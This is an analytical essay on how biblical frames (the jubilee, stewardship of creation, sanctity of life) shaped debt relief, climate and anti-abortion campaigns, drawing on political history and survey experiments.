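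Spencer Bachus, a conservative from Alabama, chaired a House subcommittee that could have stopped the bill. Beckmann recalls that Bachus had hardly thought about world poverty before members of a Catholic parish and a Presbyterian church in his district came to see him early in 1999. He became one of the bill's main sponsors. At a committee meeting Bachus, a Southern Baptist, held up a statement by the pope and said he did not see how any Christian could read it and disagree. He also called the bill a gift to the poor for the 2,000th birthday of Christ. This is fairly direct evidence that both the campaign's religious frame and the significance it gave to the date had reached him.

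Jesse Helms, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, used to say that foreign aid went down "ratholes". In September 2000 the rock singer Bono visited him and talked about the biblical jubilee. Bono said afterwards that Helms had wept. Busby acknowledges that the tears may be apocryphal, but Helms did support debt relief, and he told reporters that Bono was "led by the Lord". His former aide Mark Lagon remembered him as a "bit choked up about children in need", and said Christian conservatives had reached him before the meeting. Lagon thought Helms's support could sway up to 25 of the most conservative senators, who would assume that anything Helms accepted was all right.

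Other gatekeepers came to support debt relief for financial reasons. Larry Summers, the treasury secretary, thought it "phony" to keep lending poor countries money so that they could repay earlier loans, and considered writing off bad debts sound practice. John Kasich, who chaired the House Budget Committee, liked the idea that debt relief would free money for schools and health care. Jim Leach, a moderate Republican who introduced the House bill in March 1999, also saw the issue as more financial than religious, according to a member of his staff.

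Busby argues that the financial case alone could not have produced a majority. His evidence is a July 2000 House vote on an amendment adding $155 million for the international debt relief fund. It passed 216 to 211, with 26 Republicans in favour, and he names seven of them, including Bachus, as examples of religious conservatives. If three of those seven had voted against the amendment, it would have failed. The roll call does not show why they voted as they did, and some may have followed Kasich, whom colleagues trusted on spending. Still, these were the legislators the churches had been lobbying.

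The remaining opponents gave way under pressure. The television evangelist Pat Robertson asked his Texas viewers to contact Senator Phil Gramm. Sonny Callahan, whose House subcommittee controlled foreign aid spending, complained that he had "incurred the wrath of the church community worldwide" merely by making a fuss. Clinton's threat to veto the whole budget probably helped too. In October 2000 Congress approved the full $435 million Clinton had requested for that year.

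The pressure was real but fairly modest. Beckmann counted about 250,000 letters to Congress over two years, and only 6,000 people came to the campaign's national rally in April 2000. Summers later said that the administration could have chosen to do nothing without causing a "political disaster". If he was right, fear of electoral losses cannot have moved the administration, and persuasion becomes a more plausible explanation.

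### Why Japan needed a different argument

A campaign named after a chapter of Leviticus faced a much harder task in Japan, where only about a quarter of people called themselves religious and few were Christians. Japan also held nearly a quarter of the debt that poor countries owed to the G7. The Finance Ministry, which had the most say over the decision, objected on principle. Its officials believed that Japanese loans had helped Malaysia, Thailand and South Korea grow rich, and they feared that forgiveness would damage the "credit culture" and leave poor countries unable to borrow. Kenya's Anglican archbishop took the campaign's message to Tokyo, and in April 2000 Christianity Today ran a headline about Tokyo's scepticism.

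Activists and other governments therefore presented debt relief as a test of Japan's standing in the world. Japan's constitution limited what its armed forces could do abroad, so it had long relied on foreign aid to show that it was a responsible power. More than 80% of respondents in 1990s polls said the country needed to become more international. This argument also strengthened the Foreign Ministry against the Finance Ministry. Takehiko Nakao, a senior Finance Ministry official, told Busby that when every other G7 country supports an initiative, Japan tends to as well. At the Okinawa summit in July 2000, campaigners tried another secular theme with a stunt that linked debt to the "digital divide", pictured on Advocacy International's *Jubilee 2000* page.

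Japan accepted full cancellation shortly before that summit. At first it kept collecting the payments and returned the money as grants, and it began cancelling the debts themselves only after December 2002. Japan was one of the two largest creditors and agreed without the biblical frame, which is evidence against the frame being indispensable. But Japan agreed mainly because the other governments already had, and the frame had helped persuade at least one of them. Campaigners adapted their message elsewhere too, reminding Germans of the debt relief their own country had received after the Second World War.

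### How much the jubilee frame explains

In a footnote, Busby observes that Jubilee 2000 "was needed least where it was strongest". Gordon Brown, the British chancellor, already supported debt relief and could approve it with little interference, so the crowds in Birmingham were largely asking for what he already wanted. This weakens any argument that the size of the demonstrations explains the result. The British government may have been so willing partly because Oxfam and others had lobbied it for the previous decade, but that would be a success for campaigning in general, and mostly for campaigning that didn't invoke Leviticus.

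The financial stakes were also unusually low. Roodman reports that by the late 1980s the poorest countries were paying only 40% of what fell due, and that creditors forgave, postponed or went without the rest. He points out that cancelling a bankrupt's debts costs the creditor little and is worth little to the debtor. Campaigners talked up the clinics and schools that cancellation would pay for, lenders talked up their sacrifice, and neither had a reason to correct the other. Roodman thinks creditors would perhaps inevitably have written off more and more of the debt, but wonders how much longer they would have taken without 20 years of pressure.

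Busby adds in a shorter paper, *Is There a Constituency for Global Poverty?*, that debt relief had no powerful domestic opponents. Climate campaigners faced the fossil fuel industry, and campaigners for small arms control faced the National Rifle Association. Debt relief cost each taxpayer little, and most never noticed it.

The jubilee frame may well have affected how soon rich countries forgave these debts, how much they forgave, and whether Congress paid its share, though it probably did not decide whether they would forgive them at all. The best evidence for its influence is that Bachus and Helms, whom the earlier coalitions had not won over, gave religious reasons for changing their minds. Even in their cases, the new text came with a deadline, a clearer demand, celebrity lobbyists and an existing HIPC scheme to enlarge, so nobody can completely separate the effects.

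Campaigners were disappointed at the end of 2000. Christianity Today's *How to Spell Debt Relief* (2001) reported that 22 countries had pledges worth $34 billion, about a third of the $100 billion target that campaigners had settled on. The larger gains came in 2005, when the G8 agreed to cancel everything that qualifying countries still owed to the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the African Development Bank. According to World Bank figures that Busby cites, debt payments by countries in the HIPC scheme fell from 23.5% of government revenue in 1998–99 to 11.7% in 2005.

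### The moral hazard objection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the loss. Finance officials feared that if they forgave poor countries' debts once, their governments would borrow carelessly again and wait for the next rescue. Callahan shared this worry and wanted strict conditions on debt relief.

Summers, who supported relief, replied that creditors were not going to get the money back anyway, so forgiving the debt only made the accounts accurate. Economists added the idea of debt overhang, in which investors avoid a country that owes far more than it can pay because they expect the government to tax their profits to repay foreign lenders. On this view, the old debts themselves were stopping poor countries from recovering. Creditors had also conceded much of the argument by agreeing to limited relief in 1996.

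In practice governments relied mostly on conditions. A country had to manage its economy soundly for several years and draw up a plan for reducing poverty before it received full debt relief. Many campaigners hated these conditions, and the campaign wanted cancellation without them. Dan Driscoll-Shaw, who had coordinated the American campaign, asked what gave the IMF the right to speak about poverty, given the harm he believed its policies had done. But the conditions made cancellation easier for sceptical legislators to accept.

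Lenders can behave recklessly too. Driscoll-Shaw pointed to loans that had supported Argentina's military rulers and to World Bank money that Indonesia's ruling family had stolen. The relief scheme did little to discourage such lending. Roodman notes that rich governments reimbursed much of the debt that the World Bank and similar institutions wrote off, which arguably rewarded the lenders for their mistakes and let them keep lending at the same pace. Leo (2010), in *The Legacy of the Jubilee Debt Relief Movement*, found that between 1989 and 2003 the countries in the scheme took on twice as much new debt as creditors forgave.

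Debt has since become a heavy burden again. The Catholic aid agency CAFOD reports in *5 reasons to sign our debt petition* that low-income countries now spend an average of 18% of government revenue on foreign debts, up from 5% in 2014. This shows that a single cancellation did not solve the problem permanently, which the sceptics could call a vindication, but it does not show that forgiveness caused the new borrowing. Payments were still low in 2014, long after the main write-offs, and the pandemic and a different set of lenders came afterwards. The release in Deuteronomy recurs, presumably because people were expected to fall into debt again.

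### The 2025 jubilee

The Catholic Church holds a jubilee, or Holy Year, every 25 years, which gave campaigners an obvious occasion to reuse the frame. On 23 December 2024 Caritas Internationalis, the umbrella body for Catholic charities, launched "Turn Debt into Hope" at the Vatican with the Jubilee USA Network. According to USCCB's *Caritas, Jubilee USA present Holy Year debt-relief project* (2024), Pope Francis had asked the wealthiest nations to "acknowledge the gravity of so many of their past decisions".

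The campaigners used the same text but made different demands. Caritas Latinoamérica's *Transformar la deuda en esperanza* lists three: cancel unjust and unsustainable debts without policy conditions, reform the global financial system so that debt crises do not recur, and set up a permanent and binding debt framework at the United Nations. These are a sensible response to the failure of the one-off approach, but it is much harder to check whether they have been met. No single government could grant them, and they had no fixed date. Catholic News Agency's *Jubilee USA partners with Caritas International in debt relief campaign* (2024) described the effort as a five-year campaign, so even the Holy Year did not serve as a deadline.

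The creditors had changed as well. In 2000 the poorest countries owed most of their debt to governments and international institutions, whose leaders campaigners could shame. Private lenders are now the largest group of creditors worldwide, according to Finnerty and Farley's article for the British development network Bond, *At the IMF-World Bank Annuals, the UK began to set out its G20 priorities* (2026). The Catholic petition still went to "world leaders" rather than banks, according to CAFOD's *Global debt crisis explained*. Politicians could change the law, but they could no longer forgive most of the debt themselves. Banks and hedge funds also have a direct interest in resisting, so this campaign faced the sort of opponent that Jubilee 2000 had been lucky to avoid.

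CAFOD's *How is the debt campaign going at the mid point* reported that groups in 40 countries joined a "Relay of Hope" in May 2025. Economists whom Pope Francis had commissioned published recommendations in June. The petition had about 100,000 signatures worldwide partway through the year, far fewer than the 20 million Beckmann had counted for Jubilee 2000. British campaigners delivered 68,000 signatures to Downing Street in November. Helen Moseley of CAFOD writes in *Fighting for a better world in 2026* that campaigners at the time of Jubilee 2000 could send out a message and expect people to hear it, but now they compete with countless emails, podcasts and websites.

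The year ended without a major agreement. *Jubilee 2025*, a review by Debt Justice, one of the British groups involved, acknowledges that governments did not agree on a new debt framework at a UN conference in Seville, and that neither the G20 summit in South Africa nor the climate talks in Brazil delivered the reforms the group wanted. The review counts it as progress that debt was on the agenda and that the British government was considering a law on private creditors. Debt Justice was still asking for that law in August 2026. By its count, 54 countries were in a debt crisis, and only four had ever applied for relief under the G20's Common Framework, the main process for restructuring such debts (*Back to school*, 2026).

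British ministers then became more ambitious. In a speech in Bangkok in October 2026, the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain should act on debt for reasons of "both values and interests", and recalled working on the 2005 deal as a Treasury adviser (*Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, speech*, 2026). The government wants to use its coming G20 presidency to negotiate a "new deal on debt". A parliamentary question about the plan mentions longer repayment terms, lower interest rates and restructuring (McMurdock and McNeill, *Development Aid*, 2026). Finnerty and Farley welcomed the speech but warned against relying on private lenders to volunteer. They want Parliament to make these lenders join debt negotiations and to stop them suing for full repayment in British courts, because English law governs about 90% of what low-income countries owe to private lenders.

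## Stewardship of creation and climate change

Many people have read the first chapter of Genesis as permission to use the Earth however they like, which is a problem for Christians who campaign about climate change. Debt campaigners mostly avoided this kind of problem, because hardly anyone reads Leviticus 25 as an argument for collecting debts. In Genesis 1:28, God tells the first human beings to fill the earth and subdue it, and to have dominion over the fish, the birds and every other living thing. In Genesis 2:15, God puts the man in the garden of Eden to till it and keep it, and the Hebrew verb translated as "keep" can also mean "guard".

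Readers who start from the first verse usually talk about dominion, while those who start from the second talk about stewardship. Stewardship is the idea that God still owns the Earth and that people look after it for him and must answer for its condition. The verses don't strictly contradict each other, since a king may rule a country and also have a duty to protect it, but people have quoted them on opposite sides.

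### Lynn White's charge against Christianity

In 1967 the medieval historian Lynn White, in *The Historical Roots of Our Ecological Crisis*, blamed Christianity for much of the environmental damage of the modern world. He assumed that people treat nature according to what they believe about their own place in it. Ancient pagans thought that every spring, hill and tree had a guardian spirit that they had to placate before mining or cutting anything down. Christians drove out the spirits and taught that God had made everything else for human benefit, which left people free to exploit nature without worrying about offending it. Medieval scholars then studied nature to learn how God's mind worked, and modern science grew out of their efforts. When people joined science to technology in the nineteenth century, they gained powers that seemed to White to be out of control. If so, he concluded, Christianity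 "bears a huge burden of guilt".

White was a churchman and wanted Christians to rethink their religion. He proposed Francis of Assisi, who spoke of other creatures as his brothers and sisters, as a patron saint for ecologists. He also acknowledged that Byzantium was a difficulty for his argument. Its Greek-speaking Christians were as devout as those of western Europe and had the same Genesis, yet they seem to have produced no marked technological innovation after the late seventh century. White suggested that Western Christians valued action and Eastern ones contemplation. If so, something besides the text determined what people did with it. The different fortunes of the ploughshares prophecy in East Germany and the United States suggest the same.

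The American evangelical writer Francis Schaeffer replied in 1970 with *Pollution and the Death of Man*. He accepted that Christians had often treated nature badly, but thought the Bible gave them good reason to respect it because God had made it. He also criticised paganism at length. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (2014) recommends the book to anyone who wants to understand why many evangelicals reject environmentalism as a false religion. Evangelicals could find reasons in Schaeffer to protect nature and to distrust many of the people already protecting it.

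Stewardship has since become the majority view, at least in polls. Fortune (2022) reported a poll in which 80% of religiously affiliated Americans fully or mostly agreed that God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the Earth. *Divine attribution* (Djupe and Burge, 2022) cites research from 1984 in which only a third of Baptists held a stewardship belief. White said in the late 1970s that he was amused by how quickly the churches had exchanged dominion for trusteeship.

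### Noah's ark and the Endangered Species Act

American evangelicals who cared about the environment called their cause "creation care", and their first big political campaign defended the Endangered Species Act of 1973. Republicans had won the House of Representatives in 1994 with a programme that threatened the act. According to the Evangelical Environmental Network's *Remembering the Cougar* (2016), two congressmen, Don Young and Richard Pombo, had proposed legislation that would have destroyed it.

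The network's co-founder Calvin DeWitt, an environmental scientist, called the Endangered Species Act "the Noah's ark of our day" and accused Congress and special interests of trying to sink it. *Evangelicals Support Species Act*, a 1996 Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review, put the cost of the campaign at $1 million. The network planned public service announcements in 18 states, according to Religion News Service (1996), and signed up "Noah" congregations that pledged to support endangered species. DeWitt and his colleagues appeared at a Washington press conference with a Florida panther and a bald eagle. The Christian Post's *The Endangered Species Act a Modern Noah's Ark* reports that they also organised letters and telephone calls to Congress.

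The story of Noah suited this law unusually well. Noah had to take every kind of animal aboard, whether or not he could see a use for it, and the act protected obscure species as well as eagles. *Playing Noah*, a law journal article, describes opponents of such broad protection as wanting people to play God, who can choose who lives and who dies, instead of Noah, who could not. The campaign also had victims people could picture and a demand that was easy to check, since Congress would either weaken the act or leave it alone.

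The bill never became law. In 2004 the Los Angeles Times' *Faith-Based Stance on Environment* counted the campaign as a success for the evangelicals, but secular environmental groups also fought the bill, and nobody has measured who changed more votes. The secular groups had no equivalent of Ron Sider, an adviser to the network, who could tell Republicans in Congress that most evangelicals did not want the act gutted.

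### What would Jesus drive?

The network's next well-known campaign was about cars. In 2002 Jim Ball, a Baptist minister who had become its director, adapted the popular slogan "What would Jesus do?" to ask what Jesus would drive. He argued that exhaust fumes made people ill and that global warming would hurt the poor most, so Christians, who were supposed to love their neighbours, had to think about fuel economy. Ball drove a Toyota Prius, a hybrid.

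In November 2002 he joined Jewish and Christian leaders who went to Detroit to meet executives from Ford and General Motors and officials of the car workers' union. Porretto (2002) reported for the Associated Press that the religious leaders offered to urge the faithful to buy vehicles that were kinder to God's creation if the companies built them. The campaign also had television advertisements for Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and North Carolina, which it picked because they had many evangelicals, according to The Christian Century. But WWRN's *A Group Links Fuel Economy to Religion*, a reposted news report, gives the initial budget as only $65,000.

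The slogan attracted far more press coverage than the network could have bought. But it was a question that scripture does not answer, so the campaign had to supply both the answer and the reasons for it. "Kinder to God's creation" is also hard to measure. The people whose behaviour the campaign criticised were largely the people it hoped to recruit. Trinity College (2003) noted that Detroit's sport utility vehicles and pickups outsold its cars in 2002 for the first time, and churchgoers presumably bought many of them. Worldwide Faith News (2002) reported that Chevrolet, which made some of these vehicles, was sponsoring a Christian music tour.

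### The Evangelical Climate Initiative and the Cornwall Alliance

By 2004 the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents many denominations, was showing interest in climate change. Its chief lobbyist, Richard Cizik, pointed out that evangelicals were the Republican Party's base and that Republicans would presumably notice if their base began to worry about the climate. In February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders, including the pastor and bestselling author Rick Warren, launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative. In a signed statement, they said that humans were causing climate change, that the poor would suffer most, and that love of God and neighbour and the duty of stewardship required Christians to act.

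This time the campaigners wanted Congress to pass a new law to cut carbon dioxide emissions across the whole economy through a market-based scheme such as cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits. This demand was much more definite than the one they had taken to Detroit, although the statement did not say how large the cuts should be. They were also asking for much more than the Endangered Species Act campaign had, because almost everyone would have to pay somewhat more for energy.

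According to New America's *Climate Care*, activists had some hope between 2005 and 2009 that evangelicals would win over just enough Republicans to pass a climate law. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Better-established leaders of the Christian Right had reacted sharply against creation care, partly because their political allies saw it as a threat.

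The best-organised religious opponents belonged to the Cornwall Alliance, a network led by the theologian Calvin Beisner. Its founding statement, the Cornwall Declaration on Environmental Stewardship (2000), argued that a good steward develops the Earth's resources as well as protecting them. Members thought that God had designed the climate to be resilient, so modest changes in carbon dioxide were unlikely to cause disaster. They also warned that expensive energy would keep poor people poor. Both sides could therefore claim to be stewards who cared about the poor, and an evangelical could not decide between them from Genesis 2:15 alone.

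The dispute was therefore more about science and economics than about the Bible. In a 2006 sermon the evangelist Jerry Falwell claimed that, according to scientists "not on the payroll of the government", the question was still unsettled. Djupe and Burge observe that religious opponents of climate action have mostly attacked the science and the scientists. Some went further, and a book published in 2011 attacked the environmental movement as a "green dragon" that preferred death to human dominion over nature. Attacking the science was a sensible strategy, because somebody who believes in stewardship and accepts that people are dangerously warming the planet can hardly avoid concluding that people should stop.

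Partisan loyalty made it harder still for the Initiative to persuade Republicans. Pew Research Center (2022) found that political party is the main influence on Americans' views about the climate, and that highly religious Americans are less concerned largely because more of them are Republicans.

### What stewardship messages change

Researchers have tested stewardship messages more thoroughly than the language of the peace and debt campaigns. The psychologists Faith Shin and Jesse Preston ran the three studies in *Green as the gospel*, with 1,389 participants in all. In the first, a survey of 292 people, those who believed more strongly in stewardship tended to be more concerned about climate change, while those who believed more strongly in dominion tended to be less concerned. The strength of both links depended on how religious people were. In the second, an experiment with 588 participants,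 Bible passages on stewardship raised concern.

In the third study, described in the University of Illinois' *Study*, 498 people read about Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, his views on birth control, or something unrelated. The birth control article let Shin and Preston separate the effect of the pope's message from the effect of mentioning him. Those who read about the encyclical believed more strongly in climate change and were more likely to consider it a moral issue, but the size of the effect depended on what they already thought of the pope. In the experiment with Bible passages, participants answered the questions immediately after reading, so it does not show whether the concern lasted.

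Djupe and Burge found that the beliefs people profess about Genesis can be very unstable. They used a December 2012 telephone survey of 1,018 American adults, in which interviewers read two statements in random order and asked which came closer to the respondent's own view. One, the dominion statement, said that God gave human beings the right to use animals, plants and the planet's resources for human benefit. The other said that God gave them the task of living responsibly with these things, which are "not just for human benefit". Of the respondents who heard the dominion statement first, 21% chose it, compared with 55% of those who heard it second.

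Evangelicals shifted less, from 28.5% to 38.4%, compared with a shift of 42 percentage points among everyone else. A gap as large as the one among evangelicals would occur by chance less than one time in ten, which is fairly weak evidence that the order affected them at all. Some of the effect may be an artefact of the wording, as Djupe and Burge acknowledge, since the two statements sound alike and people on the telephone may pick the last one they heard. Still, someone with a settled view of Genesis would be unlikely to change sides because of the order. The result should make researchers cautious about treating dominion as a fixed belief that causes people to neglect the environment. It also suggests that a preacher could influence many people who have not thought much about the question.

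In the same survey, beliefs unrelated to scripture made more difference to people's answers about government action on climate than being evangelical did. Djupe and Burge estimated that being evangelical changed a person's answers by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for believing that humans cause climate change and 17 for believing that the weather had become more extreme. Evangelicals who accepted that humans were responsible supported government action as much as anyone else.

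*Religion, environmental guilt, and pro-environmental support* (2021) reports a larger set of studies, covering 1,970 American Christians. The researchers proposed that stewardship makes people feel guilty about environmental damage, and that this guilt makes them more willing to support a remedy. They expected belief in a God who controls events to reduce guilt. The first two studies measured these links in standardised units, where 0.10 means that a person one standard deviation higher on the first measure tends to be a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the second.

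| Link | Study 1: support for environmental organisations | Study 2: support for environmental policies |
|---|---|---|
| Stewardship belief and guilt | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Belief in a controlling God and guilt | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Guilt and support | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Stewardship belief and support, apart from guilt | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Republican identification and support | −0.13 | −0.33 |

Belief in stewardship mattered more than political party for support of an environmental organisation, but party mattered nearly three times as much as stewardship for support of government policy. In the third study, the researchers gave some participants a text about stewardship, which strengthened their belief in it. But the effect shrank at each step from belief to guilt to policy support. Multiplying the published estimates for these steps, and adding the direct effect of belief on policy support, gives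 a gain of only about 0.03 of a point on the researchers' scale of policy support.

The least encouraging results for campaigners are in Clements's (2013) sociology dissertation at Michigan State University, *The Influence of Religion and Messages from Religious Authorities*. In one experiment, 608 people recruited online considered a fictional policy to restrict water use, some of them after reading a religious or a scientific message about conserving water. Christians were as likely as anyone else to support the restrictions. But the Christian message lowered support, both in the whole sample and among the 206 Christians. In a second experiment, Clements asked people to donate real money to an organisation that protects endangered species and habitats. A religious message did not change how many people gave or how much they gave.

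These findings are compatible with Shin and Preston's because Shin and Preston asked people how concerned they were, while Clements asked them to accept a restriction or part with money. Readers may agree that God wants them to care for creation and still resent hearing it from someone who wants to limit their water. The water experiment included fairly few Christians, so other researchers would need to repeat it before anyone concluded that scripture backfires.

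A more recent study suggests that many churchgoers hear very little about the climate from their clergy. Stylianos Syropoulos and Gregg Sparkman used a national survey of 1,600 American religious leaders, conducted in 2019–2020 according to ICPSR's *Climate change beliefs among Christian religious leaders and their congregations* (2025). Nearly 90% of the Christian leaders believed that humans contribute to climate change, but about half had never mentioned it to their congregations and only a quarter had done so more than once or twice. In a separate survey of nearly 1,000 Christians, respondents guessed that about half of Christian leaders denied the human role, which is about five times the real figure, according to Syropoulos and Sparkman's *Research shows that a majority of Christian religious leaders accept the reality*.

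The researchers then recruited another group of nearly 1,000 Christians and told about half of them how many leaders accept human-caused climate change. These participants became more likely to say that climate action was consistent with their church's values, and that voting for a politician who opposed it was not. The 90% figure somewhat overstates leaders' acceptance, though. Boston College's *Climate silence* explains that it includes 30% who think humans play only a minor part, and a pastor who believes that might well see no need for a climate law. The experiment also measured what people thought their church stood for, not how they later voted.

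### A duty without a single act

Stewardship seems to affect attitudes more readily than it produces a specific demand, probably because a steward's duty covers everything in creation and never ends. Two people who accept it completely may disagree about whether to deal first with owls, car exhaust, tap water or power stations. "Keep the garden" also sets no date on which anyone can check whether people obeyed, whereas the jubilee law required creditors to do a particular thing in a particular year.

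The stewardship frame also does not single out an offender. Almost everyone in a rich country burns fossil fuels, including churchgoers, and the psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff have argued that people rarely see unintended harm as a moral wrong. Campaigners can blame an oil company or a government, but they need evidence about emissions and lobbying to make that case, because Genesis does not establish it.

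The Endangered Species Act was an exception because its opponents, Young and Pombo, had proposed something specific that evangelicals could ask Congress to reject, while the frame itself did not specify an action. The Evangelical Climate Initiative had to persuade people to adopt a complicated new policy, and its members had no biblical verse to cite in support of tradable permits. This suggests that campaigners can use a broad duty more easily to defend an existing protection than to design a new one, though three campaigns by overlapping groups are weak evidence for a general rule.

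### The belief that God is in control

Some believers accept that they should look after the Earth but do not think humans could ruin it. Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman from Michigan, told constituents in 2017 that God was much bigger than us and that "if there's a real problem, he can take care of it". William Wolfe, a conservative Southern Baptist activist, wrote in 2022 that God had promised never to destroy the Earth again. Wolfe was alluding to the end of Noah's story, the same story DeWitt had used to defend endangered species. In Genesis 9:11, though, God promises only that there will never be another flood to destroy the earth.

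John Kane and Samuel Perry tested the effect of believing that God controls the Earth in *Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat*. In a survey of 5,321 Americans, those who agreed more strongly that "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth" were less concerned about climate change, even after accounting for politics and other religious characteristics. Kane and Perry then randomly assigned 3,333 adults to read an invented article about God's control of the Earth, a nearly identical one in which religious scholars agreed that humans are in control, or nothing.

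Compared with people who read that humans control the planet's future, people who read that God does were less likely to call climate change a major problem or to think it needed new policies. They were also less likely to request information from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a government agency that studies the climate. This last result is valuable because it measures behavior. But the study compared two opposing messages, and *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* reports that the article about human control had the stronger influence. Much of the gap therefore came from people who became more worried when they read that the planet's future was up to them. This is better news for campaigners than the title suggests, since they can choose to deliver that message.

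Other evidence is more mixed. In Djupe and Burge's analysis, belief in a God who directs events no longer predicted opposition to climate action once they controlled for whether people thought humans were warming the planet. That does not refute Kane and Perry, because if trust in God's control makes people doubt that humans can change the climate, controlling for those doubts hides part of its effect. In the third study on environmental guilt, participants who read a text about a controlling God unexpectedly came to believe more strongly in stewardship, perhaps because the text reminded them whom they were working for. Expecting the end of the world soon made only a small difference in Djupe and Burge's survey, and only among people who thought the weather was getting more extreme.

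Believers may object that God will not let humanity perish, whether the warning is about climate change, nuclear war or superintelligence, which some Christians already connect with the end times. The objection is strongest against the largest claims, because people who are certain of it have still seen God let people die in floods and famines. Scripture also describes many disasters that God permits after people ignore a warning, including the destruction of Jerusalem. A preacher who notices that the congregation is making this objection can therefore answer it from within the faith. A scientist who responds with more evidence about the size of the danger may not persuade these listeners, since they already believe that God can deal with a danger of any size.

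## Sanctity of life and the campaign against abortion

Opponents of abortion had an advantage over Christians who campaigned on climate change, because they could name a single act and campaign to ban it. They hold that human life is sacred because God creates it, that nobody may deliberately kill an innocent person, and that this protection begins at conception. In the United States they spent almost fifty years trying to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling in which the Supreme Court found a constitutional right to abortion, and they succeeded in 2022.

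### The doctrine and its texts

The doctrine draws on four passages. In Genesis 1:27 God creates human beings in his own image, and in Genesis 9:6 he gives this as the reason anyone who sheds human blood must have their own blood shed. Exodus 20:13 is the commandment "You shall not kill". In Psalm 139 the poet praises God for knitting him together in his mother's womb. Only the psalm concerns life before birth, and it is a song of praise rather than a law.

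Pope John Paul II gave the doctrine its fullest official statement in the encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995). He acknowledged that the Bible never addresses deliberate abortion and so does not directly condemn it. But he argued that because the Bible describes God as knowing and caring for people in the womb, the commandment against killing must cover them too. He cited genetics as evidence that a new human life begins at fertilisation, and added that even the probability that an embryo is a person was enough to rule out killing it.

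That last argument resembles the case for acting on catastrophic AI risk, since both are arguments for giving something up to avoid an uncertain harm. But everyone agrees that an abortion ends the embryo's development and the dispute is over what the embryo is, whereas people who doubt an AI catastrophe usually doubt that it will happen.

John Paul also wanted Catholics to "call things by their proper name". He complained that people used vague phrases such as "interruption of pregnancy" to hide what abortion was.

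### A victim, an act and a demand

Catholics led the early American campaign, but they did not argue mainly from scripture. In *The Pro-Life Movement*, the historian Daniel Williams (2022) writes that they appealed to human rights, the Constitution and the "right to life" in the Declaration of Independence. They lost badly at first. Thirteen states loosened their abortion laws between 1967 and 1970, and supporters of the changes portrayed their opponents as Catholics forcing church dogma on everyone else. Four states then repealed almost all restrictions in 1970, and by 1972 New York's hospitals were performing 200,000 legal abortions a year. The numbers alarmed many people who had not been involved before. Christianity Today's *When being pro-life didn't make you Republican* reports that an alliance of Catholics and mainline Protestants (the older and generally more liberal denominations)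 resisted looser laws in more than two dozen state legislatures in 1971 and 1972.

Photographs also helped the campaign. Before the mid-1960s most Americans had never seen a picture of a foetus. Now they could see one at 19 weeks that looked like a tiny, fully formed baby. Williams writes that, according to opinion surveys, such photographs were the key to the campaign's victory in a 1972 referendum in Michigan. John Paul later observed that an unborn child cannot even cry to defend itself. The photographs partly made up for that by giving the campaign an identifiable victim. Ultrasound later showed parents moving images of their own child, and campaigners built the 1984 film *The Silent Scream* around an ultrasound recording of an abortion.

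Campaigners against abortion chose their words as carefully as their pictures. Common Dreams (2012) described a National Right to Life Committee media guide that told supporters to say "unborn child" or "baby" and never "fetus".

The demand was also simple. Before 1973, campaigners asked state legislators to keep abortion illegal. Afterwards, they asked for a constitutional amendment or for judges who would overturn *Roe*. "Overturn *Roe*" was short enough to put on a sign, and anyone could tell whether it had happened.

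Campaigners mostly blamed doctors and clinics for abortion. Few wanted to send the woman to prison, even though she would seem to share the guilt if abortion is the killing of a child. ChurchLeaders' *SBC Apologizes to Sexual Abuse Survivors, Reaffirms Pro-Life Beliefs* describes a Southern Baptist resolution that condemned "predatory organizations" such as Planned Parenthood, the country's best-known abortion provider. Its drafters left out any call to punish women, although a vocal minority in the denomination had begun to push for such punishment.

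### The Southern Baptists as a test of scripture alone

Evangelicals treat the Bible as their highest authority, yet most of them were slower than Catholics to oppose abortion, which suggests that scripture alone is not enough to create a frame. In the early 1970s, according to KFF Health News, opposition was strongest in places such as Catholic New England, not in the evangelical South.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, is the clearest example. In 1970 a poll by one of its own boards found that most of its pastors supported abortion in several situations, including rape and a risk to the woman's mental or physical health, as The Conversation's *The history of Southern Baptists shows they have not always opposed abortion* reports. The following year delegates adopted the Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolution On Abortion*. They affirmed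 "a high view of the sanctity of human life, including fetal life", and then asked members to work for laws that would allow abortion in four circumstances:

- rape
- incest
- clear evidence of severe foetal deformity
- likely damage to the mother's emotional, mental or physical health

The delegates were already using the phrase "sanctity of human life", but to support laws more permissive than most states then had. When the court decided *Roe*, an analysis from the denomination's news service said the decision had advanced "religious liberty, human equality and justice", according to the Biblical Recorder. In 1974 the delegates reaffirmed their earlier position in the *Resolution On Abortion And Sanctity Of Human Life*, calling it a middle ground between abortion on demand and the view that all abortion is murder. The first Southern Baptist resolution to support laws allowing abortion only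 to save the mother's life came in 1980 (Southern Baptist Texan's *From pro-choice to pro-life*).

In the meantime, evangelicals had argued over several biblical passages and reached different conclusions (Williams, 2025, *Evangelicals and Abortion Debates in the Late 1960s and Early 1970s*).

| Passage | What it describes | How evangelicals used it |
|---|---|---|
| Exodus 21:22–25 | The penalty when fighting men injure a pregnant woman | To argue that a ban on all abortions was too strict |
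| Genesis 2:7 | God breathes life into Adam, who becomes a living soul | To argue that a person's life begins with the first breath |
| Luke 1:44 | The unborn John the Baptist leaps for joy in his mother's womb | To argue that a foetus is already a person, since Luke uses the same Greek word for newborn babies |

W. A. Criswell, a conservative president of the Southern Baptists, appears to have held the second view. Most evangelicals were closer to Kenneth Kantzer, a seminary dean, who thought scripture did not say when the soul arrives but that a foetus had immeasurable value as a potential human being. They could therefore accept abortion for a few medical reasons and oppose it otherwise. Because they had recently changed their minds about contraception, they also did not want to condemn another practice that the Bible did not address.

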